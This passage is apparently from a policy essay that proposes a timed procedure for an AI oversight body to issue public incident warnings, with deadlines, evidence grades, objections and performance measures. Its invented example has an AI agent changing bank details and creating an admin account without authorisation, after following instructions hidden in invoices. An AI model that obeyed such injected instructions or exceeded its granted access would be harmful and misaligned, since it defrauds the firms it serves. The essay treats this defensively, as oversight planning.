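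Employees are an important source of such warnings. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 protects developers' employees who report certain risks. LawAI points out that outside evaluators get no such protection.

### Eight steps and a clock

This procedure is for a body that can publish under its own name. One official, here called the warning director, makes every decision to publish or wait. A deputy takes over at night and when the director is on leave. Time is counted from the arrival of the first credible report.

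| Step | Deadline | Task | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Hour 4 | A duty officer checks that the report is genuine, looks for similar ones and asks whether anyone is in immediate danger | Proposal |
| Threshold | Hour 12 | The director writes down a range for the probability of danger, the harm a warning would prevent and the cost of a false alarm | Decision theory, but the inputs are estimates |
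| Legal check | Hour 12 | Lawyers confirm the power to publish, remove trade secrets and check that the notice does not automatically bar the company from contracts | Statutes and court rulings |
| Reply | Hour 36 | The developer has 24 hours to correct the draft | Recall cases and arithmetic, no trial |
| Notice | Hour 40 | The body publishes, with a grade for its evidence | Experiments support giving figures; the grades are a proposal |
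| Advice | In the notice | The body recommends one or two actions, without hedging them | WHO rates the evidence as moderate |
| Update | 72 hours after the notice | The body publishes what has changed, even if nothing has | Experiments support admitting doubt early; the interval is a proposal |
| Review | 30 days after the notice | Someone other than the director compares the decision with what happened | Proposal |

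If somebody could die or suffer a serious injury, the body should publish within 12 hours and give the developer two hours to reply. Only the director can extend a deadline, and must record which fact is missing and when staff expect to have it. The time limits are deliberately short enough to force a decision before most investigations could finish. Nobody has tested them, and a body should change them once it has its own records.

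The legal check includes contracts because a company may be entitled to a hearing before it loses the right to compete for work, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War.

The notice carries one of three grades. "Reported" means users or companies have described the problem. "Confirmed" means the body's staff have seen evidence of it. "Explained" means they also know the cause. The grades describe evidence rather than severity, so a "reported" danger can still be grave. The Ontario investment experiment suggests that readers pay little attention to levels on a label, so the body should always print the count next to the grade.

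Other authors have proposed parts of this system. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies file "if-then" plans before a crisis, stating what would make them act and what they would do. Mengesha takes the idea of timed escalation from the International Health Regulations and the idea of a shared vocabulary from nuclear safety. For the clock above, the most useful details in a plan would be whom to call at a developer at night and how quickly the developer can withdraw a version.

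Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that states need to know well before a crisis who will act and with what authority. They rated 13 government capabilities against a range of hypothetical AI crises. In some crises involving loss of control, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so one gap could defeat the whole response. The ratings are the team's own, and they call them illustrative. One gap can also defeat a warning procedure. A fast legal check doesn't help if the only person who can approve the notice is on a flight. Xavier likewise wants senior officials to approve thresholds in advance, so that agreed signs of danger trigger stricter controls automatically.

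### An invented incident

Suppose 40 firms using an AI agent called ExampleAgent have sent records to an oversight body. At three of them, the agent seems to have acted without authorisation, and nobody knows why. It changed suppliers' bank details at two firms and created an administrator account at the third.

The body's staff think there is about a 50% chance that other customers are in danger. Otherwise, the cause is the three firms' own settings. If other customers are in danger, a warning would prevent about £200,000 of losses a day. A false alarm would cost £1 million in lost business for the developer and staff time at firms that follow the advice. On these figures, a 50% chance justifies a warning if finding the cause will take more than five days. Engineers expect to need ten days, so any chance above 33% would justify a warning.

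The director also has to decide whether to wait for the developer's reply before issuing a warning. If the reply would expose 40% of false alarms, waiting up to two days is worthwhile, so the standard 24-hour wait is justified.

A notice written mainly to limit legal exposure might read:

"The Office is aware of reports that certain AI-enabled products may, in some cases, perform actions inconsistent with user expectations. The Office has made no determination regarding any product. Users may wish to review their settings as appropriate."

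A customer of ExampleAgent could read this without realising that it concerned them. A clear notice based on the same evidence would read:

- Notice 1, 9 March, 10:00. ExampleAgent: unauthorised actions. Evidence: confirmed, cause unknown.
- What we know: 40 firms that use ExampleAgent have sent us records. At three of them, the agent changed bank details or created an administrator account without permission. We have checked the records of all three.
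- What we do not know: the cause. It could be a fault in the agent, instructions hidden in documents it reads, or the firms' own settings. We also do not know how common the problem is.
- What we are doing: we are testing the agent and comparing the three firms' records.
- What the developer says: it has found no fault so far and is examining the same records.
- What to do now: make a person approve every payment, change of bank details and new account. If the agent has changed a supplier's bank details since 1 March, phone the supplier on a number you already had. You can keep using the agent for other work.
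- We will update this notice by 12 March, 10:00.

The accusation in the clear notice is more specific, but the body has checked records to support it. The body deliberately leaves out a percentage because firms that have had trouble are more likely to send in records. Three in 40 is 7.5%, but the true share among all customers could easily be lower. Even if the firms were a random sample, the true share would probably lie between 3% and 20%.

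Seventy-two hours later, the body publishes an update:

- Notice 2, 12 March, 10:00. This replaces Notice 1, which remains available below. Evidence: explained for most cases.
- What has changed: we now have records from 95 firms and have confirmed unauthorised actions at five. One of the three cases in Notice 1 was a mistake, because an employee had approved the new account.
- The cause: at four of the five firms, the agent followed instructions hidden in invoices. We reproduced this in 14 of 50 attempts. We do not yet know the cause at the fifth firm, or who sent the invoices.
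- The fix: the developer released version 4.2 yesterday. The hidden instructions failed in all 50 of our attempts against it.
- What to do now: install version 4.2. Keep a person approving changes of bank details until our next update.
- We will update this notice by 19 March, 10:00.

There is reason to keep advising people to check bank details even after 50 failed attempts. If one attack in 20 still worked, there would be about an 8% chance of 50 failures in a row. The unexplained case is another reason to wait before dropping the advice.

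The correction about the employee costs the body a little credibility. It would cost more if the developer announced it first.

### Objections

Sociologists who study disasters have found since the 1950s that mass panic is rare, though officials often worry that an early notice will cause it. Evidence from hurricanes and software flaws suggests that many people do too little. A more realistic danger is that organisations will overreact. Some took whole websites offline during PHP2Shell, and a hospital might switch off an agent that staff depend on. Officials can reduce this risk by naming in the notice the functions to restrict and saying that the rest can continue, though investors may still sell the developer's shares.

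A notice can also help attackers. For example, the advice "Make a person approve changes of bank details" hints to criminals what the agent can do. When attackers do not yet know of a flaw and no fix exists, the body should first send a confidential notice to the developer and the organisations most at risk, and set a date for going public. It should also prepare the public notice in advance, because secrets shared with many organisations leak. Once attacks have begun, withholding the notice mainly keeps victims uninformed. In the invented case, the body describes the hidden instructions only after the developer has released a fix, and never publishes their text.

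Political misuse is harder to prevent. A government could use warnings to punish a critic or favour domestic companies. CAISI's evaluation and the distillation advisory both served American commercial interests, whether or not they were accurate. Misuse would be easier to detect if the body ran the same tests on domestic and foreign models, published its threshold in advance, kept a signed record of each decision and listed the cases in which the director decided not to warn. It could keep that list confidential for a year to protect companies it had cleared. These measures would not stop a determined president or minister who can dismiss the director, but they would give courts and journalists a record to examine.

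Developers may report less if their reports lead to public warnings. This is presumably one reason both state laws keep reports confidential, and the worry is reasonable when companies hold much of the evidence. Aviation offers a partial answer. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation that removes names from reports but still issues alerts about hazards. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. An AI oversight body could likewise keep reports confidential and publish only the danger and the advice, after confirming the facts with users where possible.

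Confidentiality works less well for AI, because a useful notice usually has to name the product, which identifies the developer. It also doesn't guarantee prompt reporting, as Peloton's 27-month delay showed. Penalties could help, but New York's are small for the largest companies. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the developers covered, since they all have annual revenue above $500 million. Reports from users, employees and evaluators probably matter more, because a developer gains little by hiding an incident it expects the authority to hear about anyway.

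### Measuring performance

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours from first report to notice, for the typical and the slowest case | The body's own log | Careless notices are quick |
| Share of exposed users who saw the notice within a day | Delivery records and short surveys | Opening a message is not reading it |
| Share of users who acted | Developers' counts of updated versions and changed settings | Automatic updates count even if nobody read the notice |
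| Share of notices corrected, and hours taken to correct them | Published version history | A body can avoid corrections by warning only when it is certain |
| Share of serious incidents that the public first heard about elsewhere | Comparison with press reports and company disclosures | Nobody can count incidents that remain secret |
| Accuracy of probability estimates | Comparison of recorded estimates with outcomes | A few cases prove little |
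| Number of reports from each developer | Intake records before and after public notices | A rise can mean more incidents or more honesty |

A body should publish how quickly it issues warnings together with how often it corrects them, since it can improve either figure by neglecting the other. It also needs a comparison group to estimate how many users acted because of a warning. It can create one by sending notices in random order, as in the Heartbleed study.

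The accuracy of the estimates takes the longest to judge. If the director records a 50% chance of danger in 20 cases, the danger should prove real in about 10, but anything from 6 to 14 would be consistent with good estimates. A body that issues five notices a year would need several years to detect a moderate bias. It can learn faster by also recording estimates for the reports it decides not to publish.

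Most of these figures don't identify a company, so confidentiality rules give little reason to withhold them. Cal OES must produce its first anonymised incident report in 2027, and could include the number of reports it received, how long each took to review and how many led to a public warning.
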